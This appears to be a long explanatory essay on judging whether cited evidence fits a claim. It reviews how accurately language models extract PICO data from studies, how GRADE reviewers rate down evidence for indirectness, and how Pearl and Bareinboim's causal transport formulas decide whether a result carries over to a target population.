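Language models reading whole papers fill in about nine in ten fields correctly, roughly as well as human reviewers. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) report that Claude models with a human checker extracted data with 91.0% accuracy during six real reviews, compared with 89.0% for people working without AI. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a wider gap, with 93.1% for an automated system and 79.7% for graduate-level researchers. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* covers psychology papers that map how symptoms or traits are connected, where Claude 4.6 Opus got 91.3% of fields right and GPT-5.2 got 88.7%. On cancer trials, Ahuja and colleagues' system scored 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the same model in a single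 pass.

These totals mix PICO with many other fields, and accuracy varies between slots. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) reports background items, such as eligibility criteria, demographics and interventions, separately from outcomes. Three models from 2024 made no error on 82% to 92% of background items but only 28% to 81% of outcomes.

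The scoring behind the background figures was more lenient than it looks, because "no error" meant that the model had found about 80% or more of the information. A model that listed four out of five exclusion criteria could get full marks, even if the missing one ruled out the reader's mother. Scoring each criterion separately would be better for checking claims.

Models do best on facts that papers state outright. In *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, two modes of GPT-5 extracted the comparator, sample size and age almost as well as humans. They did worse on details that depended on context, and one mode sometimes inferred that patients had other illnesses. *ClinicalTrialsHub* (2025) reports scores of 0.99 out of 1 for both a Gemini and a GPT model on eligibility criteria, minimum age and sex. A Claude model scored 0.77 on all three, but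 it also trailed on nearly every other field, so it was probably not especially weak on population.

Small models that see only abstracts do worse. Hao, Duan and Wang (2026), in *Advancing Evidence-Based Medicine for Population, Intervention, Comparison, and Outcome Element Recognition*, tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama using the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the model finds. With the best prompt, the model averaged 73.9% across population, intervention and outcome. Further training raised the score for interventions to 79.3%. A phrase counted only if it matched the human annotation word for word, so some of the errors would have been harmless in a check. Hao and colleagues left out comparisons because papers report them inconsistently.

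Running two models helps less than one might hope. Disagreement between them is a good reason to recheck an answer, but agreement doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, gave both models eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Both models were fully correct on 315 of 384 fields (82%). The paper reports that at least one was correct on 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in its breakdown add up to 339 (88%). On 43 fields, both models were wrong or both were incomplete.

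Even at 90% accuracy per field, a checker that fills in six fields would get all six right for only 53% of sources (0.9 to the sixth power) if errors were independent. The real share may be higher because errors probably cluster in badly reported papers. Newer models may also do better than those in most of these tests.

In Gartlehner and colleagues' comparison, the most common error, with or without AI, was missing an item. This leaves a blank that can prompt someone to check again, whereas an invented item, such as an illness the patients did not have, may produce a false match between the claim and the source.

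### Slots outside medicine

The same method works in other fields with different slots. The table suggests rough equivalents for law and for claims about AI systems.

| Medicine | Law | Claims about AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People or conduct that the rule covers | Model and version |
| Intervention and dose | Statute or rule, in a particular version | Prompt, tools and settings |
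| Comparison | Rule that would otherwise apply | Another model, or people |
| Outcome | Legal question that the court decided | Measure, and who or what did the scoring |
| Setting | Jurisdiction and level of court | Task and language |
| Date | Date of the decision, and whether it still stands | Date of the test |

Social policy research is closer to medicine, since it also compares groups. In *InterveneBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro extracted the same definition of the groups from 89.2% of studies and the same outcome from 83.1%. Those figures measure how often the models agreed, and both models could be wrong about a study they agree on.

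#### Law

In law, jurisdiction and date most often decide whether a ruling supports a claim. A ruling by the Supreme Court of California binds lower courts in California on questions of state law, but judges in Texas don't have to follow it. Date matters because a ruling can be overruled. Roe v. Wade was good authority for a constitutional right to abortion in the United States from 1973 until June 2022, when the Supreme Court overruled it. A mismatch in medicine usually weakens the evidence by degrees, whereas an overruled case gives no binding support.

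Legal research software makes such mistakes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. The tools gave answers that were false or misdescribed their sources 17% to 33% of the time. The causes included citing cases from the wrong jurisdiction and citing overruled cases. These rates include other errors too, so they are an upper limit on how often the tools relied on law from the wrong place or time.

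#### Claims about AI systems

The record of a claim such as "chatbots give worse medical advice to people who write badly" needs to name both the model that answered and the model that judged the answers, because changing the judge can reverse the finding. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three models judge the same medical answers, and the judges' agreement was barely better than chance (mean kappa 0.118). When an OLMo model judged one set of answers, prompts without much detail led to more advice to seek medical care than detailed prompts did. When a Qwen model judged the same set, they led to less, and both results were statistically significant. All the judges were small open models, and stronger ones might agree more often.

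Prompts can matter as much. In Oami and colleagues' tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted 27.8% of outcomes without error using the original prompt, and 63.0% when it was also told to review its answer and fix any problems.

The same paper shows why the test date needs its own entry. It came out in April 2026, but the researchers began running the models in May 2024, through public websites where they did not control the exact version. Someone who cites it for what "current chatbots" can do would be describing an older generation of models.

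## Judging whether the difference matters, as evidence graders do

Every study differs from its target in some respect, so a checker that rejected a claim for any difference would reject almost everything. Reviewers who use GRADE have to decide which differences matter. *GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) explains how, and *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) revises that advice.

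### Certainty levels

Reviewers using GRADE rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low, based on all the studies that measured it. A treatment can therefore have high-certainty evidence on deaths and low-certainty evidence on pain. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low.

Reviewers then look for five problems: flawed study methods, imprecise estimates, unexplained disagreement between studies, missing unpublished studies, and indirectness (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023, *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews*). They *rate down* the evidence for a problem by lowering its level, usually by one, though a very severe problem can lower it by two. Evidence from trials can fall at most three levels, because "very low" is the lowest level.

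### Would the effect be different?

For each substantial difference between the study and the target, Guyatt and colleagues ask reviewers to judge how likely it is that the size of the effect also differs substantially. The more likely that is, the stronger the case for rating the evidence down. A difference alone is not enough, so reviewers who have no reason to think a drug works differently in women can apply results from men without lowering the rating.

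Severity of illness is sometimes an *effect modifier*, a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) describes a pooled analysis of three trials that compared higher and lower ventilator pressure in 2,299 patients with lung injury. The higher pressure seemed to reduce deaths among patients with severe disease (relative risk 0.90, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.00), but the estimate for those with mild disease was an increase (1.37, 0.98 to 1.92). Someone with only the results from severe cases could recommend a harmful setting for mild ones.

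Schünemann and colleagues find that example fairly convincing, but they warn that most apparent differences between subgroups turn out to be spurious. Guyatt and colleagues also consider real ones uncommon. They rank the four PICO elements by how often a difference justifies rating down:

| Element | Likelihood of rating down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Low | Relative effects are usually similar across populations |
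| Intervention | Intermediate | It depends on the biology, and on how many patients stopped or switched treatment |
| Comparison | Substantial, if an effective treatment already exists | A new drug may beat a placebo but not the existing treatment |
| Outcome | High | Improvements in a substitute measure often fail to benefit patients |

This ranking applies to relative effects, such as "the drug cuts heart attacks by a quarter". Absolute effects vary much more. If 4% of patients would otherwise have a heart attack, that drug prevents one heart attack per 100 patients, but if 20% would, it prevents five. A claim that the drug "prevents five heart attacks per 100 patients" can therefore be badly wrong for a low-risk group even if the relative effect is the same.

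The 1980 opioid letter is a more extreme case because Porter and Jick had no comparison group and reported only how often addiction occurred. That frequency depends heavily on who the patients are and how long they take the drug, so GRADE's reassurance about populations does not cover it. A checker needs to know whether a claim gives a relative effect, an absolute effect or a plain frequency before deciding how much a difference in population matters.

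Reviewers can compare results for old and young patients to see whether age matters when studies include both. If nearly all the patients are young, they have to reason from biology or from similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues admit is less secure. Causal diagrams can set out that reasoning more formally.

### How the evidence was found

*Core GRADE 5* distinguishes between indirectness that turns up during a search for direct evidence and indirectness that reviewers accept on purpose.

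Reviewers seeking direct evidence include only studies that fit their target. The patients in those studies may still be somewhat older than the target patients, come from other ethnic groups or have more additional illnesses. These differences rarely change relative effects, so reviewers usually don't need to rate the evidence down for them. Guyatt and colleagues list three exceptions: patients who did not take the treatment, substitute outcomes, and poor comparison treatments.

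Reviewers search for indirect evidence when direct evidence is missing or too uncertain to be much use. They already know that these studies differ substantially from their target, so they have to consider rating the evidence down.

Indirect evidence can provide more certainty than direct evidence, even after being rated down. One review team compared mechanical and biological heart valves for dialysis patients who needed a replacement. Mechanical valves require long-term blood thinners, which can cause bleeding, but the studies comparing the two valves provided very low certainty about bleeding. The team therefore pooled five trials of the blood thinner warfarin against placebo in other populations. Bleeding was about three times as frequent with warfarin (rate ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). After rating down for the difference in population, the team had moderate certainty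 that mechanical valves increase bleeding.

Guideline panels sometimes miss indirect evidence. A panel may report "no evidence" for a treatment in children when adult trials exist. Other panels use indirect evidence without saying so. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study which found that most recommendations labelled as expert opinion rested on indirect evidence.

A program that retrieves passages by topic has neither screened the studies against a target nor deliberately looked for indirect ones. Unless something in the system filters by population and treatment, it is safer to treat its sources as if they came from a deliberate search for indirect evidence, and to ask whether each difference matters.

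### Why two panels can rate the same trial differently

Systematic reviewers, who gather all the studies on a question by a set method, can usually choose a question that fits the available trials. Guideline panels have to answer the questions that patients and doctors bring them, even if the best evidence fits poorly. According to the 2011 text that MAGICapp reproduces, indirectness of populations and interventions therefore matters more for guidelines than for systematic reviews. Substitute outcomes and missing head-to-head comparisons matter equally for both.

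In one example from Schünemann and colleagues, trials of music therapy for autism tested structured methods, which are more common in North America than in Europe. A North American panel could treat the results as direct evidence, while a European panel might rate the evidence down one level.

The purpose of the decision can have the same effect. The colonoscopy trial described earlier is indirect evidence for a patient who has decided to attend, but direct evidence for a health minister deciding whether to send invitations, because some people will always ignore them. The minister can expect about two fewer cases of bowel cancer per 1,000 people invited over ten years, while the estimate for people who attend is about six fewer. Guyatt and colleagues add that evidence can also be direct for a patient but indirect for a minister. A demanding exercise programme might work well in a trial full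 of committed volunteers, but a minister could learn little from that result about typical patients.

So if an AI system gave the minister and the patient the same accurate sentence about the trial, it would commit an implied mismatch in only one of the conversations.

### Published examples of rating down

The *GRADE Handbook* gives a useful sense of scale. GRADE's newer online book has replaced its section on indirectness, but these ratings still illustrate how reviewers choose between none, one and two levels:

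| What researchers studied | Target | Levels down |
|---|---|---|
| Simvastatin for preventing deaths from heart disease | The same drug, taken at night instead of in the morning | None |
| Structured music therapy | Less structured therapy, as in Europe | One |
| Stool tests to prevent deaths from bowel cancer | Colonoscopy for the same purpose | One or two |
| Antiviral drugs for seasonal flu | The same drugs for avian flu | Two |
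| Any treatment in animals | The same treatment in people | Usually two |

#### Population

The panel that rated the flu evidence lowered the rating by two levels because the avian virus might respond far less to the drugs. This was a specific biological reason to expect a different effect, and a stronger reason than the fact that the patients had another disease.

Trial evidence for two covid-19 treatments became less direct because the virus changed, although the patients stayed much the same. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that the antibody treatments casirivimab-imdevimab and sotrovimab reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. The omicron variant then emerged with changes in the part of the virus that the antibodies bind to. No trials had tested the treatments against omicron, but laboratory work showed that they neutralised it much less well. The WHO's panel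 concluded that the original trials had become very indirect evidence, and it strongly recommended against the treatments. A citation to those trials that was sound in 2021 was therefore misleading a year or two later, even though the wording of the claim and the source had not changed.

Evidence about harms often applies to other patients better than evidence about benefits does. A drug's side effects are likely to be similar whatever disease it is treating, so Guyatt and colleagues suggest rating down the evidence on harms by one level or not at all when it comes from patients with another condition. Reviewers have done this for steroids in chronic hives, using results from other inflammatory diseases. A source can therefore support an answer's claim about side effects but not its claim about benefits.

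#### Intervention

Many participants in a trial may stop taking the treatment. In one trial of the antidepressant nortriptyline as an aid to quitting smoking, 901 adults received the drug or a placebo alongside nicotine replacement. After a year, 11% of the nortriptyline group and 9% of the placebo group had stopped smoking (relative risk 1.26, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.87). But four weeks after the quit date, only 59% of the nortriptyline group were still taking the drug. The trial is therefore indirect evidence about the drug's effect on people who take it as intended, and Guyatt and colleagues think this much non-adherence would surely justify rating down the evidence if that effect is the one in question.

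Treatment switching, which cancer trials often allow when patients get worse on one drug, is harder to judge. *GRADE concept 4* (2023) classifies this as indirectness, because even a well-run trial measures only the effects of the treatments patients received. How far to rate down the evidence, if at all, depends on what share of the comparison group received the tested treatment and how large the effect appears to be.

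Guyatt and colleagues work through trials of two kidney cancer drugs, sunitinib and interferon-alfa. Patients whose cancer progressed on interferon could move to sunitinib or a related drug. If the target is a choice between starting with sunitinib and starting with interferon but switching if it fails, the trials are direct. If the target is sunitinib alone against interferon alone, the switching is a problem, and its importance depends on the result:

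- If the two groups had survived equally well, nobody could tell whether interferon was just as good or whether the later sunitinib had rescued the patients who started on interferon.
- If the sunitinib group did better despite the switching, it would have done better still without it.

The sunitinib group did better (relative survival 1.3, 95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5), so the conclusion that sunitinib is superior does not need to be rated down. The size of its advantage is less certain, and a claim that cites 1.3 as the benefit of sunitinib over interferon alone probably understates that benefit. A checker would have to pass the claim of superiority and query the claim about its size, even though both cite the same result.

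Sometimes readers can't tell what the intervention was. Trial reports described cardiac rehabilitation so poorly that real programmes differed substantially from the ones that had worked. Guyatt and colleagues count an inadequate description as a reason to rate down the evidence, which suggests that an "unknown" in the intervention slot should sometimes count against a claim.

#### Comparison

A drug can look good because it was compared with a poor treatment. In eight trials of newer antipsychotics, the comparison group received 20 mg of haloperidol a day, well above the recommended dose, which made the newer drugs' side effects look mild. Of 49 American multiple myeloma trials that enrolled patients between 2010 and 2020, seven started enrolling patients into an inferior control treatment after evidence for a better one had been published. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven.

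Claims about such trials often leave out what the new drug was compared with. "The new drug has fewer side effects" sounds like a comparison with normal treatment, and a checker that leaves the comparison slot blank will miss that the trial used an excessive dose of the comparison drug.

A placebo trial can still support a modest claim about how a drug compares with standard treatment. Reviewers who wanted to compare burosumab with standard treatment for a rare bone disease found only a trial against placebo. They treated its results as the largest difference to expect between burosumab and standard treatment, and lowered their rating of the evidence by one level.

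#### Treatments never compared head to head

If some trials have compared drug A with a placebo and others have compared drug B with a placebo, reviewers can estimate how A compares with B. The estimate is sound only if the two sets of trials were alike in their patients, methods and other care. Their similarity is always open to some doubt, so Schünemann and colleagues rate down the evidence by at least one level.

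One review of aspirin after heart bypass surgery pooled three trials of a low dose and two of a medium dose, all against placebo. The relative risk of a blocked graft was 0.74 with the low dose and 0.55 with the medium dose. Dividing 0.55 by 0.74 gives a relative risk of about 0.74 for medium against low, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 1.06. The medium dose may be better, but the patients in those two trials may have differed from those in the low-dose trials in ways that nobody measured, so graders lowered the rating of this evidence by one level. They lowered the rating by two levels for a comparison of 12 antidepressants, based on 117 trials, because the report gave no information about how similar the patients were.

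*Core GRADE 5* leaves these comparisons to separate guidance on networks of trials, such as *Advances in the GRADE approach*. The comparisons matter for checking citations because an AI system can easily write "A works better than B" and cite one placebo trial for each drug. Both sources may be accurate and about the right patients, but neither compares A with B.

#### Surrogate outcomes

A *surrogate outcome* is a measure that researchers use in place of something patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates are quicker and cheaper to measure, but when later trials measure the real outcome, treatments that improved the surrogate often help less than expected.

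The number of levels to take off depends on how closely the surrogate is tied to the outcome that matters. New treatments for kidney disease may improve the body's handling of calcium and phosphate, but that is many steps away from a heart attack, so Schünemann and colleagues would take off two levels. They would take off one for calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, which are closer to a heart attack, and one for bone density as a surrogate for fractures.

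A gap in time raises the same issue. In one review, three weeks of relaxation training reduced disruptive behaviour in people with learning disabilities at three months, but the reviewers wanted to know the effect at nine months or more. The *GRADE Handbook* rates the evidence down one level for this gap, while the 2011 text in MAGICapp says that one could argue for either one level or two.

Reviewers can also make clear in their wording that a finding is inferred. Reviewers of two procedures for a narrowed heart valve wanted to compare patients' long-term symptoms, but the six eligible trials, with 458 patients, had measured only the area of the valve opening. They labelled their outcome "heart failure symptoms as inferred from mitral valve area" and rated the evidence very low, partly because it was indirect and partly because the results were imprecise and inconsistent. An AI system could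 similarly write "The drug improves bone density, which may mean fewer fractures", which a bone density trial can support.

### How often reviewers rate down

Reviewers rate down evidence for indirectness much less often than for risk of bias or imprecision. Šuster and colleagues collected 13,440 ratings from systematic reviews published by Cochrane. Reviewers rated down for risk of bias 7,969 times, for imprecision 7,377 times and for indirectness 1,388 times (about 10% of ratings).

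Daou, Riera and Pacheco (2025), in *Reasons for Downgrading the Certainty of Evidence for Indirectness*, found a similar rate in Cochrane reviews of surgery for broken bones, where indirectness lowered the certainty rating for 26 of 212 outcomes (12%). Of those 26 downgrades, 14 concerned only the outcome measure, and four concerned the population and intervention together. Fewer concerned the intervention than one might expect, given that surgeons often complain that trials don't reflect their own techniques and experience. Daou and colleagues suggest that the differences between operations may not matter much, or that GRADE may be poor at detecting those that do, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

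Neither figure is a good estimate of how often AI answers cite indirect evidence. Cochrane reviewers choose which studies to admit, and that removes most mismatches before anyone rates them. A chatbot has to answer whatever question it gets, so its position is more like a guideline panel's. Daou and colleagues suspect that guideline panels rate down for indirectness more often than Cochrane reviewers do.

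### How well people agree

*The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* (Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues, 2013) tested whether raters agree on the overall quality of evidence. Encouraging results from such studies can hide disagreement about indirectness, because two raters may grade the same evidence "low" for different reasons.

Llewellyn, Whittington and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence*, looked at each problem separately. Two researchers answered a fixed checklist about nearly 30 pooled analyses, and a statistical model turned their answers into ratings. Agreement was good on indirectness (kappa 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.94) but very low on whether the population and the intervention applied to the question. The researchers' disagreement about populations barely affected the final rating because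 they agreed on whether the outcome was a surrogate, and the model gave that answer the most weight.

In a second test, a researcher new to GRADE used the checklist, while an experienced member of the GRADE group rated the same 15 reviews in the usual way. They agreed on indirectness for 14 of them. This agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it appears, because the ratings varied too little for the researchers to calculate kappa. Llewellyn and colleagues attributed the one disagreement to differences in knowledge of the subject.

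Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues, in *From the Trenches* (2012), had pairs of experienced reviewers rate the evidence in three reviews. On directness, the pairs agreed in every case for two of the reviews and in 41% of cases for the third, where one rater had called everything direct. But the directness ratings covered only surrogates and head-to-head comparisons, and left out populations because published guidance conflicted. One manual treated an indirect population as a reason to rate down the evidence, while another left that question to whoever makes the recommendation.

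So there is very little evidence on the judgement that matters most for wrong-population claims, and the evidence that exists is discouraging. Anyone who plans to test an automated check against human ratings, or to train software to predict GRADE ratings, should first measure how well the raters agree on population alone.

### The demand for a systematic procedure

Critics point out that reviewers have standard methods for assessing bias, inconsistency, imprecision and publication bias, but nothing comparable for indirectness. The low agreement on populations supports this criticism. Reviewers are right to ask how likely it is that the effect differs, but two reviewers can answer from different knowledge of biology and have no agreed way to resolve their disagreement.

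GRADE's defenders have long replied that the system was never meant to remove judgement. Schünemann and colleagues accept that raters will sometimes legitimately disagree, and say that GRADE's contribution is to make the reasons explicit so that others can dispute them. *Core GRADE 5* also considers a more quantitative method for surrogate outcomes, in which reviewers assume specific numbers and model the likely benefit to patients. Guyatt and colleagues left it out because they expected it to add little rigour.

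This reply is reasonable for a panel of specialists who will discuss their disagreements, but less helpful for software that has to judge thousands of citations without discussion. Recent work has moved towards the critics' position. In February, Guyatt, Eachempati and colleagues (2026) published a procedure, *A decision algorithm for assessing indirectness in core GRADE*. In September, Holger Schünemann, who chairs the GRADE working group, led a Cochrane training session, *Evaluating indirectness when rating the certainty of evidence using GRADE* (2026), on "a more analytical and structured approach to rating". In a case study, Eachempati, Guyatt and colleagues (2026) broke a causal argument into links and graded each one, though they say the method needs formal development. It is too early to know whether this work will improve agreement about populations.

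### What a checker can take over

A checker can rate indirectness in levels, as GRADE does, without adopting the whole system. The labels "supported" and "unsupported" can't describe the warfarin trials, which studied the wrong patients but still gave the best available answer. Three verdicts would be enough to start with: no level down, one level down and two levels down. The checker should store this verdict separately from any overall grade, because most of the fracture outcomes were already at "very low", where further indirectness cannot change the grade.

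The invented claim about balance classes in Wales, for example, said that the classes prevent injuries from falls in people over 75, and it cited a trial in women aged 70 to 85 who had fallen in the past year. Nothing suggests that the classes would have a different relative effect in men. The women's earlier falls probably raised their risk, which would matter if the claim gave a number of injuries prevented, but it doesn't. The trial's dates don't overlap with the council's plans, but that doesn't matter either. The outcome does matter, because the trial counted all falls and the classes might mainly prevent harmless stumbles. It is reasonable to grade the evidence down one level, and the system could reword the claim to say that the classes reduce falls and may reduce injuries.

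Small differences are harder to add up. Llewellyn and colleagues noticed that the experienced GRADE rater tended to ignore any limitation too small to lower the rating by a level on its own, while their statistical model counted every limitation and produced lower ratings. Either rule is defensible, but a checker has to pick one and apply it consistently.

Each verdict also needs a written explanation of why the effect might differ. Reviewers in one fracture review justified a lower rating with the words "study population included children with sprains only", but did not say why a sprain would respond differently from a fracture. Reviewers in another objected that researchers had measured the outcome too early, because the children's casts stayed on for three weeks. A reader can see why that matters and can argue with it. For three of the 26 outcomes, the reviewers gave no reason.

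Finally, the target has to be set before the checker looks at the source. The sunitinib trials are direct evidence for one target and indirect for another, so a checker that chooses the target afterwards can nearly always find one that fits. Llewellyn and colleagues gave both raters the same PICO in advance, and Hartling and colleagues suggest deciding at the start of a review which outcomes count as surrogates. For an AI system, this means filling in the target slots from the user's question before retrieval begins and keeping them unchanged when the answer is checked.

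## Working out with causal diagrams whether a result transfers

Researchers who state their assumptions can use causal theory to answer the GRADE question of whether an effect is likely to differ in the target population. They draw a diagram of what causes what, mark where the two populations may differ, and work out whether the result carries over, either as it is or after an adjustment. A program that checks citations will rarely have the data to do all of this, but it can use the theory to decide which facts about the target population to ask for and when to answer "cannot tell".

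### Causal diagrams and the do-operator

A *causal diagram* joins variables with arrows that run from causes to their direct effects. Suppose older people are more likely to take a certain drug, and both age and the drug affect the risk of a heart attack. The diagram has an arrow from age to the drug, and arrows from both age and the drug to heart attacks. Leaving out an arrow is a strong assumption, because it means one variable has no direct effect on the other.

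Even if the drug did nothing, people who took it would have more heart attacks than people who didn't, because they are older. The *do-operator*, a notation developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes this pattern from a real effect. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happen to take treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if everyone received x. In the diagram, do(x) deletes every arrow pointing to the treatment, since age no longer influences who takes it. A randomised trial does much the same in practice, so it can measure P(y | do(x)) for the people who enrol.

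In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) extended these diagrams to pairs of populations. A *selection diagram* shows the variables and arrows that the two populations share, plus nodes labelled S. Each S node points to a variable that may be determined differently in the two populations. An S node that points to age, for instance, means that the age distributions may differ. Someone who draws no S node pointing to heart attacks is assuming that people of the same age on the same treatment have the same risk in both populations.

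An effect is *transportable* if the assumptions in the diagram, data from the study population, and observational data on the target together determine a single value for the effect in the target, without a trial there. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that researchers usually list "threats" to generalization rather than state the conditions under which it would be sound, because an explicit assumption invites criticism.

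### The transport formula

In the formula below, P refers to the study population, P* to the target, and z to a variable such as age. A set of variables is *S-admissible* if, among people who share the same values of those variables and receive the same treatment, the outcome is equally likely in both populations. To check this on the diagram, researchers delete the arrows into the treatment and see whether any path from an S node to the outcome stays open when they compare only people with the same values. If none does, the set is S-admissible. For example, if the only path from S to heart attacks runs through age, comparing people of the same age closes it, so age is S-admissible.

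The derivation takes three steps:

1. Split the target by age: P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x)). This is true of any population.
2. No treatment changes anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) is just P*(z), the share of the target at each age.
3. If age is S-admissible, P*(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | do(x), z), which the trial measured.

Together these give the *transport formula*:

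P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from a source such as a census or hospital records. Statisticians have reweighted results in this way for a century. Pearl and Bareinboim added a test for when the reweighting is valid.

#### A worked example

Suppose a trial found that a treatment helps younger patients and harms older ones. The numbers are invented.

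| Patients | Events without treatment | Events with treatment | Share of trial | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 20% | 16% (4 points fewer) | 70% | 20% |
| Older | 30% | 33% (3 points more) | 30% | 80% |

In the trial, the average effect was 0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.9, or 1.9 fewer events per 100 patients. In the target population, it is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = +1.6, or 1.6 more. The treatment has the same effect on each age group in both places, but the average effect changes sign because the age mix differs. A claim that "the treatment reduces events by 1.9 points" would be accurate for the trial but would mislead anyone making policy for the target population.

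The average effect changes sign when older patients make up four-sevenths of the population (about 57%). A checker therefore only needs to know whether the target population's share of older patients is above or below 57% to judge whether the treatment helps on average. For a single patient, the sum has only one term, the effect in that patient's own age group. An older patient should expect 3 points more, whatever the population average.

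Reweighting can also introduce error. If the trial's difference in effect by age were spurious, as Schünemann and colleagues say most subgroup differences are, and the true effect were 1.9 points fewer at every age, the formula would replace a correct estimate for the target population with a wrong one.

### Similar data, different formulas

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a Los Angeles trial in New York. They work through three versions of the problem. In each, a measured variable differs between the cities for a different reason.

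| Variable that differs | What to do with the Los Angeles result | Data needed from New York |
|---|---|---|
| Age, which affects the outcome | Reweight the age-specific results | Age distribution |
| Language skill, which affects nothing relevant, while ages are the same | Use it unchanged | None |
| A biological marker that the treatment changes | Reweight by the marker levels that each treatment produces | Marker levels among treated and untreated people |

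When age differs, the formula already given applies.

A difference in language skill is more likely to mislead. Suppose nobody recorded age, but both cities tested people's language skills, which tend to improve with age. More New Yorkers pass the test. If that is only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, and the cities have the same age distribution, the average effect is the same in both and needs no adjustment.

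Reweighting by test results would introduce an error. Using the earlier numbers, suppose both cities are 70% younger and 30% older. In Los Angeles, all the older people pass and none of the younger ones do, so the trial finds 3 points more events among people who pass and 4 points fewer among those who fail. In New York, all the older people pass, along with enough younger ones to bring the pass rate to 70%. Reweighting gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−4) = +0.9 points, but the true effect in New York is still −1.9 points.

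Suppose instead that 70% of New Yorkers are older and that only older people pass, as in Los Angeles. The test results are the same as before, but this time +0.9 is right. No one could distinguish the two situations using the test scores alone. Choosing the right estimate requires knowing why the scores differ between the cities, which is why Pearl and Bareinboim describe transportability as a causal notion and not a statistical one.

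The marker case matters for surrogate outcomes. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering cholesterol, and the populations differ in how strongly cholesterol responds to it. Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, sets the formula for this case beside the other two. In the notation of the 2014 paper, it is:

P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

The weights are now the proportions of people at each cholesterol level among those in the target population who take treatment x. Suppose the drug lowers cholesterol in 80% of trial patients but only 40% of target patients, and nobody's cholesterol falls without it. If 10% of people whose cholesterol falls have a heart attack, compared with 20% of everyone else, the drug prevents 8 heart attacks per 100 patients in the trial and 4 per 100 in the target. Weighting by P*(z) would assume the same cholesterol levels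 with and without the drug, so the estimated effect would be zero.

This formula works only if no hidden factor influences both who takes the drug in the target population and how their cholesterol changes. If such a factor might exist, researchers could run a small trial there that measures only cholesterol, which would still be much quicker than waiting for heart attacks.

### When no formula exists

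Sometimes the data do not determine the answer. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) proves this with a small diagram in which a hidden factor affects both the treatment and the outcome, and an S node points directly to the outcome.

The proof uses abstract variables, but a medical example is easier to follow. Half of all people carry an unmeasured gene, and everyone who carries it, and no one else, chooses to take a certain drug. In the study population, people recover if they carry the gene or take the drug, but not if they do both. A trial there finds that half of the patients given the drug recover, as do half of those not given it. In the target population, researchers can only observe, and they see everyone recover.

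At least two rules would explain what researchers see in the target population. Under the first, everyone recovers whether or not they take the drug. Under the second, people recover if they carry the gene and take the drug, or if they do neither. The second rule also predicts that everyone recovers, as long as all carriers take the drug and nobody else does. If doctors gave the drug to the whole target population, everyone would recover under the first rule, but only the carriers, who are half the population, would recover under the second. Larger studies of the same kind would not help, because both rules predict exactly the same data. Researchers would need a trial in the target population or another assumption.

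The 2013 paper also gives an algorithm that finds a transport formula whenever one exists and otherwise returns the part of the diagram that rules one out. So "cannot tell" is sometimes a proven limit of the available evidence, which more reading will not change.

Combining several studies can occasionally give the effect in a target population when no single study can. One trial might supply the effect in older people, another the effect in younger people, and a survey the target's age distribution. Pearl contrasts this with the usual practice of taking a weighted average of all the studies, which he calls "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". An AI answer that cites five trials in the wrong population is not much safer than one that cites a single such trial. A sound claim about the target may need citations to both a trial and a census, neither of which supports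 it alone.

### Harmless differences and hidden ones

Some visible differences between populations do not affect whether a result transfers. Pearl and Bareinboim show that researchers can ignore an S node that points only to the treatment, so a checker that counted such a difference as a mismatch would raise a false alarm. For example, if twice as many people take a drug in the target population as in the study population, that alone does not change the drug's effect, because the trial assigned the drug at random.

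A difference that stops a result from transferring may not appear in a description of the patients. The covid-19 antibody trials, for example, became indirect evidence because the virus changed. In a selection diagram, that change is an S node pointing directly to the outcome, and no reweighting by age, sex or illness would correct for it. A checker that compared only the patient populations would have found a good match.

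The number of PICO slots that differ is therefore a poor guide to whether a finding transfers.

### Who knows enough to draw the diagram?

This method depends on having the right diagram. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram takes more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, because someone must say which mechanisms the two populations share. Someone who knew nothing about the target would have to point an S node at every variable, and the trial would then contribute nothing to conclusions about the target.

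They reply that anyone who applies a result elsewhere already relies on such assumptions, and a diagram lets critics see them and object to a particular arrow. This is a good answer to people who think they can avoid assumptions by avoiding diagrams. But a diagram doesn't supply the missing knowledge, and a neat one may make a guess look better founded than it is.

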